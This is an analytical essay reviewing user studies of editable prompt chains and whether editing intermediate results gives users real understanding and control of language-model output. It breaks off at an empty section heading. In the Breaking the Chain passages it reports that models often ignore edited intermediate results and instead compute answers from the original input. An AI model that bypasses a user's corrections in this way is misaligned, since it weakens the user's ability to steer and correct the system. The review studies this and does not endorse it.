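# Do editable prompt pipelines make language-model systems easier to understand and correct? The evidence from user studies

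## What is an editable prompt pipeline, and what could make it transparent?

A prompt pipeline is software that splits a task into several runs of a language model and passes text from one run to the next. It is editable if a person can read and change the text passed between runs, then rerun the remaining steps. Designers hope this makes the model easier to understand and correct than it is in a chat window, where the user sends a request and gets back a finished answer. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tested this in user studies, first on short writing tasks and later on assistants that plan and carry out long jobs with software tools.

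The basic unit of a prompt pipeline is the language-model call, in which a language model runs once on one prompt and returns one output. A large language model is a program that continues a text with plausible words, and the prompt is the text it continues. According to Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a prompt usually contains an instruction that sets the general behaviour, some context such as the earlier dialogue, and the task itself. The model can only produce text, so the surrounding software reads that text and carries out any other action, such as running a search.

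### A chain, step by step

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) connected such calls and let users edit what passed from one call to the next. Their running example is rewriting blunt feedback on a talk as a friendly paragraph with concrete suggestions for each problem. The feedback is that an imaginary speaker, Alex, puts too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage his audience.

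With a single call, the user describes the whole task in one prompt and pastes in the feedback. When Wu and colleagues tried this, they got a paragraph that was mostly impersonal and lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. It is hard to know what to do next, because no edit to the prompt would obviously produce more advice about the crowded slides.

Their alternative is a chain: several calls connected so that the output of one becomes input to the next. Each call is a step, with its own prompt, input and output, and the output of any step before the last is an intermediate result. The chain for Alex's feedback looks like this:

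| Step | Instruction in the prompt | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split | "Split the feedback paragraph into a list of Alex's presentation problems." | The original feedback | Too much text; no clear structure; does not engage with audience |
| Suggest | "Given Alex's presentation problem, the following is a list of suggestions." | One problem, such as "Too much text" | Use more graphics; use bullet points |
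| Compose | "Write one friendly paragraph to cover all the problems and suggestions for improvement." | All the problems and all the suggestions | The friendly paragraph |

The suggest step runs once per problem, which makes five calls in all. Running it separately keeps the suggestions for one problem from influencing those for the others. Between calls, ordinary code splits the numbered list of problems into items and inserts each item into a prompt template. Every call uses the same model, and only the prompt and a setting for how random the output should be differ.

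The compose step receives only the two lists, not the original feedback. If the split step drops the remark about the audience, no later step can recover it, and the paragraph will most likely leave it out. However, the user can notice the omission by comparing the three problems in the feedback with the two in the list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information as a risk of chaining. They also note that a chain that handles problems separately can miss a connection between them, as when a speaker is both unengaging and too quiet.

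To work out what a single step can do, they sorted 73 demonstrations of language models into eight operations. A step can classify its input, extract information from it, rewrite it, split it into points, or combine points into one text. The other three operations, which they group as generating new material, are looking up a fact, listing ideas and inventing freely. They kept the operations small because models at the time did poorly on tasks with several parts and tended to repeat themselves in long outputs.

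That reason for splitting work has probably weakened as models have improved. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, still recommends chains for tasks that divide cleanly into fixed parts, but advises that one well-prepared call is usually enough for many applications. Besides improving accuracy, a chain lets users inspect the steps of a task and intervene, a benefit that does not depend on the model being weak.

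### What a user can edit

The interface that Wu and colleagues built shows the chain as a flow chart. Next to it, a detailed view of the selected step includes the full text of its prompt. Users can change the chain at three levels.

The most local change is to edit one step's prompt, for example to ask the suggest step for shorter suggestions, which leaves the other steps as they were. A user can also change an intermediate result by adding, deleting or overwriting text. In the paper's example, someone replaces the suggestion "read outlines" with "emphasize main points", and the new wording goes into the compose step's prompt as if the model had produced it. Whether the final paragraph follows the edit depends on the model and on what else the later prompts contain. Users can also alter the structure of the chain, such as by inserting a classify step that checks whether each suggestion is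 practical. A structural change can overwrite the existing chain, so the interface requires users to switch into an editing mode first.

These edits require different kinds of knowledge. Correcting the list of problems requires some familiarity with Alex's talk, repairing a prompt requires a sense of how the model responds to wording, and restructuring the chain requires some idea of which steps are likely to work. Editing an intermediate result also fixes only the current run. If the split step tends to overlook the last remark in a piece of feedback, it will probably do so again with another talk unless the user also changes the prompt. A study in which people successfully edit intermediate results therefore gives little evidence that they could fix the pipeline itself.

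### The crowdsourcing origin

Researchers split work among people in this way before they did it with language models. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, like the one who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors and inserted a single character. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase put ten alternatives in the middle of the sentence.

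Their remedy was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps those that at least 20% of them marked. Five workers then rewrite each passage. Five new workers vote out the rewrites that contain language errors or change the meaning. Bernstein and colleagues separated finding from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will pick the easiest error and ignore the rest. The separation also improved the interface, because the software could match each rewrite to its passage and offer the writer a menu of alternatives there.

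Wu and colleagues took their inspiration from this tradition, which carries over fairly directly to language models. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) illustrates Find-Fix-Verify with one model finding the errors in a news story, another repairing them and a third checking the repairs. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues surveyed 107 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and chains and rebuilt three of the workflows with language models. They conclude, however, that repeated runs of a model do not vary as different people do, and that models are limited in their ability to validate their own output. A verify step run by the same model is thus a weaker check than one done by five fresh workers, which leaves more of the checking to the user.

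### Chains, agents and reasoning text

The designer of the feedback chain set the order of its steps before anyone ran it. Anthropic calls such systems workflows and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Weber, like some other authors, calls any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of control. In that sense, an agent is a language-model system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as calls to software tools.

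An agent given the feedback on Alex might open his slides, draft a paragraph, judge the draft and start over, and nobody could predict how many calls it would make. Some agents write a plan first, and some of those let the user edit it. Like a list of problems, the plan is an intermediate result, but it describes what the system is about to do, and the system may depart from it. In the planner-executor design that Weber describes, one component writes the plan, others carry out the subtasks and report back, and the planner then revises the plan, so a user's approval of the first version doesn't cover the later ones.

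Some developers prefer fixed stages for this reason. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) reports the argument that, when a task's stages are stable and known in advance, a fixed sequence of calls gives less variable results and is easier to debug. This is an engineering argument, and user studies are needed to show whether the people who operate such a system find its faults more easily.

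A single call can also produce visible steps. Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, often called "chain of thought", and on the screen this can look much like a pipeline. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues exclude it from their survey because everything happens within one call. When the model produces its answer, the original request is still part of its input, so the answer can depart from the reasoning. The designer of a chain can withhold the request from the last step, as in the feedback example, so that the step has to work from the intermediate results. An interface can let users edit reasoning text, but the software must then start a new call with the edited text in the prompt, which in effect turns the reasoning into a chain.

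Even a fixed chain shows only what passes between calls. The user can see "Too much text" go into the suggest step and "Use more graphics" come out, but not the computation that connects them. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the model as a black box and propose to have it "do less" in each call. This makes the output of each call easier to check, since anyone can compare a list of three problems with a paragraph of four sentences. It does not explain the output, so a user who deletes a silly suggestion does not learn why the model produced it.

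Looking inside a model call takes other tools. *PatchLens* (2026) offers two of them to people without a research background. The logit lens translates a model's internal states into words layer by layer, and activation patching copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes. In a study with 61 non-experts, the researchers could not detect a difference in knowledge between people who used PatchLens and people who used an established teaching tool. They claim neither an advantage for PatchLens nor equivalence between the tools, so it remains unclear how much seeing a model's internals helps ordinary users.

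### What "transparent and controllable" can mean

People who build these systems use "transparency" to mean several things. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early adopters building multi-agent systems applied it to displays of what the agents are doing, to fact checkers and metrics for judging outputs, and to step-by-step traces that a developer consults after something goes wrong. It helps to ask which of four claims a user study's result supports: that users feel informed, can predict the system, can find its errors, or can correct them.

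User ratings measure perceived transparency and control. Wu and colleagues asked participants to agree or disagree, on a seven-point scale, that the system was transparent about how it arrived at its result and that they could roughly track its progress. A similar item asked whether they felt in control and could steer the system towards the goal. Both ratings were higher for the chain than for a single prompt box. These feelings have some value of their own, since people tend to avoid tools that make them feel helpless, but they can increase without any gain in understanding. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations, which misrepresent how a model reached its output, raised people's trust. Similarly, a flow chart with three boxes might let users roughly track a system's progress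 without teaching them anything about the model.

Researchers need to test whether people can predict the effect of an edit. They could delete "no clear structure" from the list of problems, leave the suggestions for that problem in place, and ask participants whether the final paragraph will still mention structure, then run the chain and compare the result with the predictions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses a similar design for chatbots. Participants wrote the instructions for a chatbot, and one group saw a forecast of its personality before chatting with it, while a control group did not. The researchers assessed how accurately participants anticipated the chatbot's behaviour.

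Showing users more steps does not guarantee that they will better predict what an edit will do. *LEGOUI* (2026) examines a system that generates user interfaces in stages. It distinguishes how the system interpreted a request, what the system added itself, and how an intermediate decision will affect later stages. Users need the last of these to predict the effect of an edit, but the system supported it least clearly. The researchers also warn that giving every intermediate item equal emphasis may do little to improve users' judgement.

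A study that measures whether people find errors needs errors that the researchers planted or labelled beforehand. It should also count false alarms, because a user who distrusts every suggestion will catch all the bad ones. Bernstein and colleagues used known errors and counted false alarms when they tested their crowd workers. In the proofreading test, the workers caught 33 of 49 errors. In the shortening test, the verify stage removed 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites but also threw out 15 that were fine. Counting only hits would have made that stage look better than it was.

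Finding an error doesn't guarantee that a user can correct it. Bernstein and colleagues reported the two separately, and the proofreading workers fixed 29 of the 33 errors they had caught. The gap could be wider in a pipeline, because the user may repair the list of problems and still get a paragraph that doesn't reflect the repair. A test of measured control would set a target in advance, such as a paragraph with exactly one suggestion per problem, and record how many participants reach it, how long they take and what else changes. It also needs a baseline, meaning the system without the feature under study, since anyone can correct a short paragraph by retyping it. Better final paragraphs are not enough to show control, because a chain may produce them when nobody has edited anything.

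## Did chaining beat a single prompt in the first controlled study?

In Wu and colleagues' study of 20 people, the chain did better than the single prompt on nearly every measure. Participants said that it was more transparent and gave them more control. They also revised the model's text more often instead of rerunning the model, and outside judges usually preferred the results. However, the researchers did not test whether participants understood the system better. They had also built the chains in advance and worked out a good way to divide each task, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from seeing and editing the steps.

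### The two interfaces and the two tasks

The participants worked at a large software company as designers, linguists, data analysts and software engineers outside machine learning. All had seen a language model demonstrated, but half had never written a prompt. They are reasonably representative of office workers who are comfortable with software, but not of the general public.

In this within-subject study, each participant did one task twice, once with a chain and once in a single-prompt interface called Sandbox. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one interface overall. Ten participants rewrote the feedback on Alex's talk as a friendly paragraph with one to three suggestions per problem. The other ten made flashcards for a trip to Paris. They needed at least ten pairs of English and French sentences, as diverse as possible and suited to their own travel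 plans.

The feedback chain had the split, suggest and compose steps already described. The first step of the flashcard chain listed types of interaction a visitor to Paris might have, such as conversations about accommodation. The second wrote English sentences for each type, and the last translated each sentence into French. The researchers chose this task because models at the time had difficulty producing long lists without repetition.

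Sandbox looked much like the chain interface but had only one text box and a run button. The user typed a prompt, the model's continuation appeared in the same box, and the user could edit the text and run the model again. Both interfaces let the user adjust the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Both also ran the same model, so a difference in models can't explain the results. The model was a version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and no special training for dialogue. Wu and colleagues considered it roughly equal to GPT-3.

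Wu and colleagues gave Sandbox users default prompts that they knew worked reasonably well, so that both interfaces had a fair start. These prompts, printed in an appendix, matter for interpreting the results. One of the two feedback prompts asked for the friendly paragraph directly. The other asked the model for suggestions and then asked it to combine the problems and suggestions into a paragraph, which covers most of the chain's steps. All three flashcard prompts asked directly for sentences and their translations, without listing situations first.

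After a half-hour tutorial on both interfaces, participants had up to 25 minutes with each. In the chaining interface, they could edit prompts and intermediate results from the start, but the researchers asked them not to change the order of the steps until the end. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then filled in a survey and gave an interview.

### What participants said

In the survey, participants rated both interfaces on the same five items, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The figures after the ± sign appear to be standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied between participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect on the ratings.

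| Survey item | Chain | Sandbox | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control: "I felt I had control"; "I can steer the system towards the task goal" | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 1.3 | below 0.001 |
| Thinking through: the system "helped me think through what kinds of outputs I would want" and how to do the task | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 3.6 ± 1.3 | below 0.001 |
| Match with the goal: "I'm satisfied with my final results"; "they met the task goal" | 6.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 1.1 | 0.002 |
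| Collaboration: "I felt I was collaborating with the system" | 5.7 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Transparency: the system "is transparent about how it arrives at its final result", and the user could more or less follow how far it had got | 5.4 ± 1.3 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.002 |

The largest gap was for thinking the task through. Wu and colleagues report a test statistic of 0 for this item, which most likely means that no participant rated Sandbox above the chain. The collaboration result is the weakest and the only one that would fail a strict correction for testing five items, which requires a p-value below 0.01.

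Transparency received the lowest of the chain's five ratings, although the paper's title puts it first. The Sandbox ratings for transparency also varied more than any others, so participants may have interpreted the question differently, since it is not obvious what it would mean for a text box to be transparent about how it arrives at a result.

### What participants did

The researchers also logged the text before and after every run, which gave them evidence of participants' behaviour as well as their opinions. Participants reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time on average in Sandbox, compared with 36% in the chain. Wu and colleagues compare these unchanged reruns to rolling the dice again.

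The kinds of edits participants made also differed. In Sandbox, 45% of edits discarded the model's output, 14% added new content and 41% refined the existing text. In the chain, 18% discarded output, 5% added content and 77% refined the text. Participants seem to have found more worth keeping in the chain's output.

The logs don't show whether participants spent most of their effort correcting intermediate results. Wu and colleagues counted any change to existing text as refinement if it didn't fit another category. For the chain, this included changes to a step's instruction and to the labels in its prompt, as well as to the data passing between steps. The 77% therefore includes both repairs to a single run and repairs to the pipeline. For example, changing "suggestions" to "short suggestions" in a prompt counted the same as deleting a bad suggestion.

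The researchers also let participants change the order or type of steps in the pipeline. Five were happy with the default, while the other 15 each proposed at least one change, and 11 of those 15 got their own version to run. This is fairly impressive for people with so little experience of prompting, although a modified chain that runs isn't necessarily an improvement. *PromptChainer* (2022), by some of the same researchers, examines how people fare when they build a chain from scratch.

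The best evidence that the chain helped comes from two independent raters. They compared each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced which, and chose the one that better met the task's goals. One rater chose the chain's result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%) and the other in 16 (80%). A rater choosing by coin toss would produce a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 about once in 85 attempts.

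But this is evidence about the final text, and it's unclear what the participants' edits contributed to it. The study had no condition in which the chain ran without user intervention. If the untouched output would have won just as often, the judges' preference came from how the researchers split up the task, and the users' control added nothing to quality; if it would have lost, the edits were essential. Running the default chains a few dozen times would have been an easy way to find out.

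The chain took a little longer, averaging 14.6 minutes against 12.4 in Sandbox. The 18% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.278), but this result is only weak evidence that chaining takes no extra time.

### How participants debugged

Participants who got a poor result in Sandbox often had no idea what to change, because they could change anything. One compared this to sitting at the controls of an aeroplane with all the knobs available but not knowing what to do with them. The chain narrowed the search by letting people look at one step at a time.

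The simplest technique was to run a single step and check its output before going on, as programmers test one component of a program in isolation. Flashcard users often found that the first step had listed topics that had little to do with travel, such as education, and deleted them before the model could write sentences about them. Three participants also liked that a satisfactory intermediate result stayed fixed while they worked on the next step. One of them complained that in Sandbox, a change anywhere could change the whole result.

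Participants could also compare parallel paths, because the chain makes a separate call for each item in a list and shows the results next to each other. One flashcard user noticed that the model wrote more useful sentences for "accommodation" than for "topics related to public transportation". This suggested that the model does better with a short keyword, such as "public transportation", than with the longer phrase.

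The comparison doesn't really support that guess, though it is a sensible one. The two items differ in subject as well as wording, and the step runs at a fairly high temperature, so some of the difference could be chance. Wu and colleagues say such experiments give users a more accurate mental model of what the language model can do, but they never checked participants' conclusions against the model's behaviour, so some may have been wrong.

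Five participants made a better comparison when they tried adding a rewriting step. They could put it at the end of the chain, where it rewrote the whole paragraph, or near the beginning, where it rewrote the individual problems. They found that the model was better at rewriting sentences than paragraphs. The researchers had expected this from the technical literature, and participants could apply the finding to other tasks. Hardly anyone made this comparison in Sandbox, because it didn't occur to people that they could give the model a shorter input.

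Once participants had an idea for a fix, they could make it in one place and see its effect on the later steps. One participant changed the "types of interactions" in the first step to places where a conversation might occur, and the chain then grouped the flashcards by airport, restaurant and street. The participant was delighted and admitted not having expected it to work so simply. They had control over the output, since they got the change they wanted, but they hadn't predicted how the chain would respond.

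Separating the steps seems to have made people bolder. Nine participants said they were more willing to intervene because they didn't have to worry about side effects elsewhere. Four flashcard users raised the temperature for brainstorming, where they wanted variety, and lowered it for translation, where they wanted accuracy. None of them did this in Sandbox, even though it had the same control.

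All of this comes from comments and interviews. Participants removed some irrelevant topics, but the researchers didn't plant any errors, so we don't know how many bad intermediate results participants let through. That probably depended a lot on the step. Anyone can see that education is an odd topic for a tourist's flashcards, but someone who needs flashcards to learn basic French would struggle to check the translations, even when the system displays them as a separate step.

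### The complaints

Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn than Sandbox, though they also praised the chains as transparent and educational. Three preferred Sandbox for trying things out. One would have picked Sandbox for speed and the chain for precision.

Sandbox's freedom also led five of the 20 participants off task. One was intrigued by the generated sentence "That man is suspicious to me" and tried to get the model to write a story about him. The researchers had to remind these five several times to return to the task. People stayed on task better with the chain, which may account for part of its lead in quality. This is an advantage for someone with a fixed goal, but it has little to do with transparency.

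Four of the 20 participants couldn't tell how a change to one entry would affect the final result, the most important complaint for judging transparency. They said that Sandbox, where prompt and result share a box, showed them the direct effect of what they did. Four is a small number, but the participants raised this themselves, and others may have had the same difficulty without mentioning it.

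Nine participants also said the chain helped them know what to expect from the model. This is compatible with the reports above, because a user can know what each step does without knowing how the steps combine. For example, a user may understand that one step lists problems and another writes a paragraph, but not know whether the paragraph will mention a problem that no longer has any suggestions.

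Wu and colleagues suspect that the trouble came from using somebody else's chain. They concede that a ready-made chain may reduce transparency if it doesn't match how the user would naturally divide the task. One flashcard user, for instance, replaced the list of interaction types with a journal of a one-day trip, so that the model would generate conversations in the order they might come up. For someone who plans a trip that way, a list of interaction types is an extra thing to decipher. Most participants worked more fluently with chains they had modified themselves.

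This concession raises a concern about products built on prompt pipelines, because the developer usually decides how to divide the task and most users will never restructure it. These users would be in the same position as the study's participants before the researchers let them restructure the chain.

### What the transparency rating can support

The claim that chains are more transparent rests mainly on one survey item, which combines two statements. Participants could agree because the system showed how it arrived at its result, or because they could roughly track its progress. A flow chart alone could be enough for them to agree for the second reason. The interviews help a little, since participants explained their ratings there, but they mostly described a feeling of knowing what was going on.

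The paper accurately describes the result in its conclusion as "a greater perception of transparency", but claims in its abstract that chaining "significantly enhanced system transparency". Someone who reads only the abstract would assume that the researchers had measured more than perception.

A test of prediction like the one in *Neural Transparency* would have fitted easily into the session. Participants were already thinking aloud, so the researchers could have asked them to say what would change before each rerun, both with the chain and in Sandbox, and scored the answers. It's plausible that participants would have predicted better with the chain, given how much they liked being able to isolate a step, but also that they would have done better in Sandbox on some edits, for the reason the four dissatisfied participants gave. We can't settle this from the ratings, and ratings of how in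 control people felt have the same weakness as evidence of actual control.

### The interface or the recipe?

Besides a view of the steps, participants in the chain condition got a way of dividing the task, a prompt and a default temperature for each step, a flow chart, and a separate box for each item. Any of these additions could have improved the ratings or the results, and comparing two complete interfaces can't separate their effects.

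Dividing the task into steps probably mattered a great deal for the flashcards. In Sandbox, four of the ten flashcard users wrote the English sentences themselves and used the model only to translate them. Wu and colleagues attribute the narrower range of topics in Sandbox to people rarely using the model to brainstorm. The chain's first step did the brainstorming for them. A note with the instruction "list some situations first" might have had much the same effect on the flashcards without new software.

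The feedback task is a fairer comparison, because one of the default prompts in Sandbox already suggested two steps. Nine of the ten users worked in two steps, asking for suggestions and then merging them into a paragraph, though three of the ten did the merging by hand. For this task, the study therefore effectively compares a chain that has software support with a makeshift chain, rather than with a single prompt. The paper doesn't report the ratings or the judges' choices by task, so we can't tell whether the chain's lead was smaller here than for the flashcards.

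Knowing the steps was evidently not enough, however, because some participants who had used the chain first still struggled to reproduce it in Sandbox. One asked in a single prompt for a translation and for further sentences about travel in Paris. The model couldn't follow this, and the participant ended up writing the English sentences. Another rebuilt the feedback chain but put all the text in one box, and became "very nervous to edit anything" because a change might affect the rest. Separate boxes would have helped this person regardless of who had devised the steps.

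I suspect that both the recipe and the interface contributed, but we can't tell from the study how much each did. A third group using Sandbox with a written description of the chain's steps could have helped separate the two. If that group had done as well as the chain users, the recipe would be the better explanation.

Later researchers have used stricter baselines. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) reports a within-subject, 16-participant study of Hippo, an interface that displays a model's reasoning as an interactive tree. The baseline was ordinary reasoning text, which the researchers also made editable, explicitly for fairness. Since participants could edit the reasoning in both versions, editability alone can't explain a preference for the tree.

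### Does the gain in quality carry over to other models?

Wu and colleagues also tested a chain without participants, on five faulty chart specifications. The chain correctly identified the broken design rule in all five, while single calls did so in at most one. However, the chain produced a useful repair in only two cases. Five cases are very few, and one of the authors judged the results, but they illustrate how showing an intermediate result can help, because a user who sees a correct diagnosis can choose another repair when the model's is bad.

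LaMDA was a weak model by current standards. In Sandbox, it failed when asked to translate a sentence and write more like it, which a modern chat assistant could easily do. Showing that chains improve output quality therefore requires newer evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

*EffGen* (2026), which presents software for building agents from small models, reports that chains of three or four steps succeeded at 86% of tasks on average, against 62.5% for single prompts. The tasks included research, analysis and programming, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The developers were testing a feature of their own software, so the result deserves some caution.

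*Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) also favours chaining, for writing digests of scholarly papers. A carefully tuned single prompt failed in three of six runs, while the chain succeeded in its only run. That one success is weak evidence, because a prompt that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding in a single run. The two systems were also writing somewhat different documents, since the single prompt forbade a topic-by-topic breakdown and the chain's final prompt required one.

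The strongest evidence against a general advantage of chaining comes from *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested pipelines on mathematics problems with 21 open-weight models. In one version, each step after the first received only the previous step's output. In another, each step also received the original problem. With gemma-3-12B and a four-step pipeline, accuracy on a standard set of problems was 15% in the first version and 55.5% in the second. A single call, in which the model reasoned through the problem before answering, got 79.5%.

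The restricted version resembles the feedback chain, whose compose step doesn't receive the original feedback. Missing information often makes a mathematics problem impossible to solve, because a list of its quantities is useless without the relationships between them. A friendly paragraph can still be good without a detail, and a user who is watching can put the detail back, which nobody could do in these experiments. So the result doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding, but we can't assume that splitting up a task will improve the output.

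Model strength alone doesn't seem to explain the results either. Bu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model that did so well with chains in *EffGen*, and hiding the problem from the later steps lowered its score by 38 percentage points on the same set of problems. The task and the information available to each step probably matter more.

Giving every step the original problem is a partial remedy. With gemma-4-12B, a newer model, this raised accuracy from 45% to 82%, close to the 86.5% it achieved in a single call. A designer could thus keep the visible steps and lose little accuracy. However, if the user has corrected an intermediate result, a last step that also receives the original request may follow that request instead of the correction.

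## Does editing an intermediate step control the final output?

Editing an intermediate result reliably controls the final output only when the model has no other way to reach an answer. In most of the experiments on this question, the last step still had access to the original task, and models often did not change their answers as the edit required.

Suppose a teacher uses a two-step pipeline to grade chemistry answers. The first step marks each of eight rubric items true or false for a student's answer. The second step gives the grade, which is the number of true items. The first step marks seven items true, but the teacher thinks the student never properly explained how potential energy relates to ionisation energy. She changes that item to false, so the grade should now be 6.

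If the second step receives only the edited checklist, the old version cannot influence it. The model might miscount, but it has nothing to regrade. If the second step also receives the student's answer, the model can form its own view of the explanation and return 7. The teacher would then see six true items next to a grade of 7, and she would have to count them to notice. (An edit can also get lost when the software regenerates later steps, which is a different fault.)

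Passing the original input to later steps can make a pipeline harder to correct, but it can also make the pipeline more accurate. Bu and colleagues' pipelines lost considerable accuracy without that input.

### How often do models follow an edit?

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models on four benchmarks, using pipelines in which the model still sees the original input. In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, so every edit has exactly one correct answer.

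The model produced an intermediate result and an answer. The researchers then edited the intermediate result, introducing an error if it was correct and replacing it with the correct version if it was wrong. They gave the model the original prompt again, with the edited text as the start of its reply, and let it complete only the final answer. The standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might have changed the text.

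To score the results, call the intermediate result m, the model's answer y and the rule C, so that C(m) is the answer that m implies. After the edit, these become m′, y′ and C(m′). The two main measures are:

- F_ID: the share of cases in which y = C(m).
- F_Strong: the share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y′ = C(m′).

In the grading example, a model that marks seven items true and gives a 7 counts towards F_ID. To count towards F_Strong, it must also give a 6 after the teacher's edit. The gap between the two measures is the share of cases in which the answer matched the intermediate result before the edit but not after it. A high F_ID alone is weak evidence that the checklist controls the grade, because the model could have worked out the grade from the student's answer and happened to match the checklist.

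These are the averages over all 12 models (some gaps differ by 0.01 from the rounded scores):

| Benchmark | Intermediate result | Edit | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | Checklist for grading a chemistry answer | Flip items | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | Query that checks a statement against a table | Change columns or operators | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
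| CRUXEval | Values of variables as a short program runs | Change a value | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues report that verdicts agreed with the checklist at an average rate of about 0.72 before the edit and 0.49 after, which matches the results when the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is excluded. With or without that model, roughly a third of the verdicts that had agreed with the model's own checklist no longer did so after the edit. This is a poor result because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed would follow half the edits.

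The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval. Its F_ID was 0.74 and its F_Strong was 0.16, so it followed the edit in about a fifth of the cases where it had been consistent before. It was also the most accurate of the 12 models at predicting the programs' outputs.

The small gap on TabFact is not a good result, because the models' answers rarely agreed with their own queries in the first place. One of the small Llama models had no gap because its answers never agreed with its queries.

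The teacher's edit above is one of the paper's printed examples, and Qwen3-8B did lower its grade from 7 to 6 in response. In the other grading example, the same model marked four checklist items true but gave a 6. The paper describes this checklist as supporting a 6, but the total under the paper's own scoring rule is 4, so the grade was inconsistent with the checklist even before the researchers corrected it. When they supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, the model gave a 2.

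Ignoring an edit can sometimes help the user. In one CRUXEval example, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the correct trace contains the value 4 and the program returns 8. The researchers changed the 4 to a 7, so the answer faithful to the edit became 14. A model that still answers 8 has ignored the edit but given the program's correct output. That would help a user who mistyped the value, but frustrate one who wanted to know what the program would return if the value were 7.

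### Corrections worked less often than introduced errors

People mostly edit intermediate results to correct them, so how often models follow corrections matters more to users than the overall scores. Somov and colleagues found that most models followed corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced an error. The difference was clearest in chemistry grading and table checking, and it also appeared with program traces. The two rates were roughly equal only in fact-checking.

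The scores in the table combine both kinds of edit, so they probably overstate how often a user's correction would work. The asymmetry also makes a user's mistake more likely to change the output than a correction. For example, a teacher who accidentally unticks a correct item may well lower the grade, but fixing the model's mistake may not change it.

It is less clear that the direction of the edit causes the difference. The researchers could correct only cases that the model had got wrong, and they introduced errors only into cases that it had handled well. The corrected cases were probably harder, so the model might have trouble with them whatever the edit. A correction also replaced the whole intermediate result with the reference version, so it could change several entries at once. Even if case difficulty explains the difference, that wouldn't help users much, because they most need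 their corrections to work on hard cases.

### Miscalculation or bypass?

A model can fail to follow an edit because it applies the rule badly, for example by miscounting the true items, or because it ignores the edited text and works out the answer from the original input. To separate these explanations, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule for them. In the grading task, the model copies the checklist into a call to a small program instead of writing a grade itself. The program counts the true items and returns the total.

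With the tool, the gap fell below 0.03 for most combinations of model and benchmark. The clearest exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B with a remaining gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B with 0.18, which seem to have had trouble writing a correct tool call. The size of the improvement is less certain than the final gap, because the paper reports two different gaps without the tool for Qwen3-8B on AVeriTeC. It gives 0.41 in the main results and 0.63 in the tool section, and doesn't explain the difference.

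The paper concludes that the gap is "largely computational". But with the tool, a program does the counting, and the model cannot insert its own answer because it only copies the checklist. The gap should therefore disappear whether the model had been struggling to count or inserting its own answer. For CRUXEval, the paper interprets the same kind of result in the opposite way, taking the tool's success as confirmation that models had been bypassing the trace.

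Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence. If the difficulty were in applying the rule, more capable models should follow edits more often. In chemistry grading they mostly do, with F_Strong rising from 0.17 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.70 for the largest. On CRUXEval, F_ID rises from 0.26 to 0.74 across the same family, but F_Strong rises only from 0.13 to 0.16. The larger models are evidently better at working out what the program returns, but not at using the edited trace.

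This fits the nature of the two tasks. Without a checklist, the models gave the right chemistry grade only 27% of the time on average, so they had little to gain from bypassing the checklist. A model that understands a short program can work out its output without the trace. Miscalculation therefore plausibly explains much of the gap in grading, and bypassing plausibly explains most of the gap in program traces.

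In fact-checking, a third possibility is that some models took the edit into account but applied a different rule from the researchers'. The printed instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist, but they don't state how many "no" answers it takes to refute a claim. The worked examples in the prompts may have made this clear. If they didn't, the tool would also fix the mismatch between rules.

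Somov and colleagues don't report two fairly simple checks that would help explain the wrong answers. They could have compared those answers with the original ones, since a model that keeps returning the old grade has probably bypassed the edit. They could also have withheld the student's answer from the last step, which would rule out bypassing, though the model would still have to do the counting.

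When nobody made edits, the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28 in table checking, from 0.59 to 0.50 in fact-checking and from 0.40 to 0.30 on program traces. Accuracy in grading stayed about the same. This is probably because the tool applies the rule to whatever the model wrote, including a faulty query. A model that answers for itself can sometimes get the right result despite a bad intermediate result. External computation gives users more control, but it also makes the output depend more on somebody checking the intermediate result.

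### Could the model simply be told to follow the edit?

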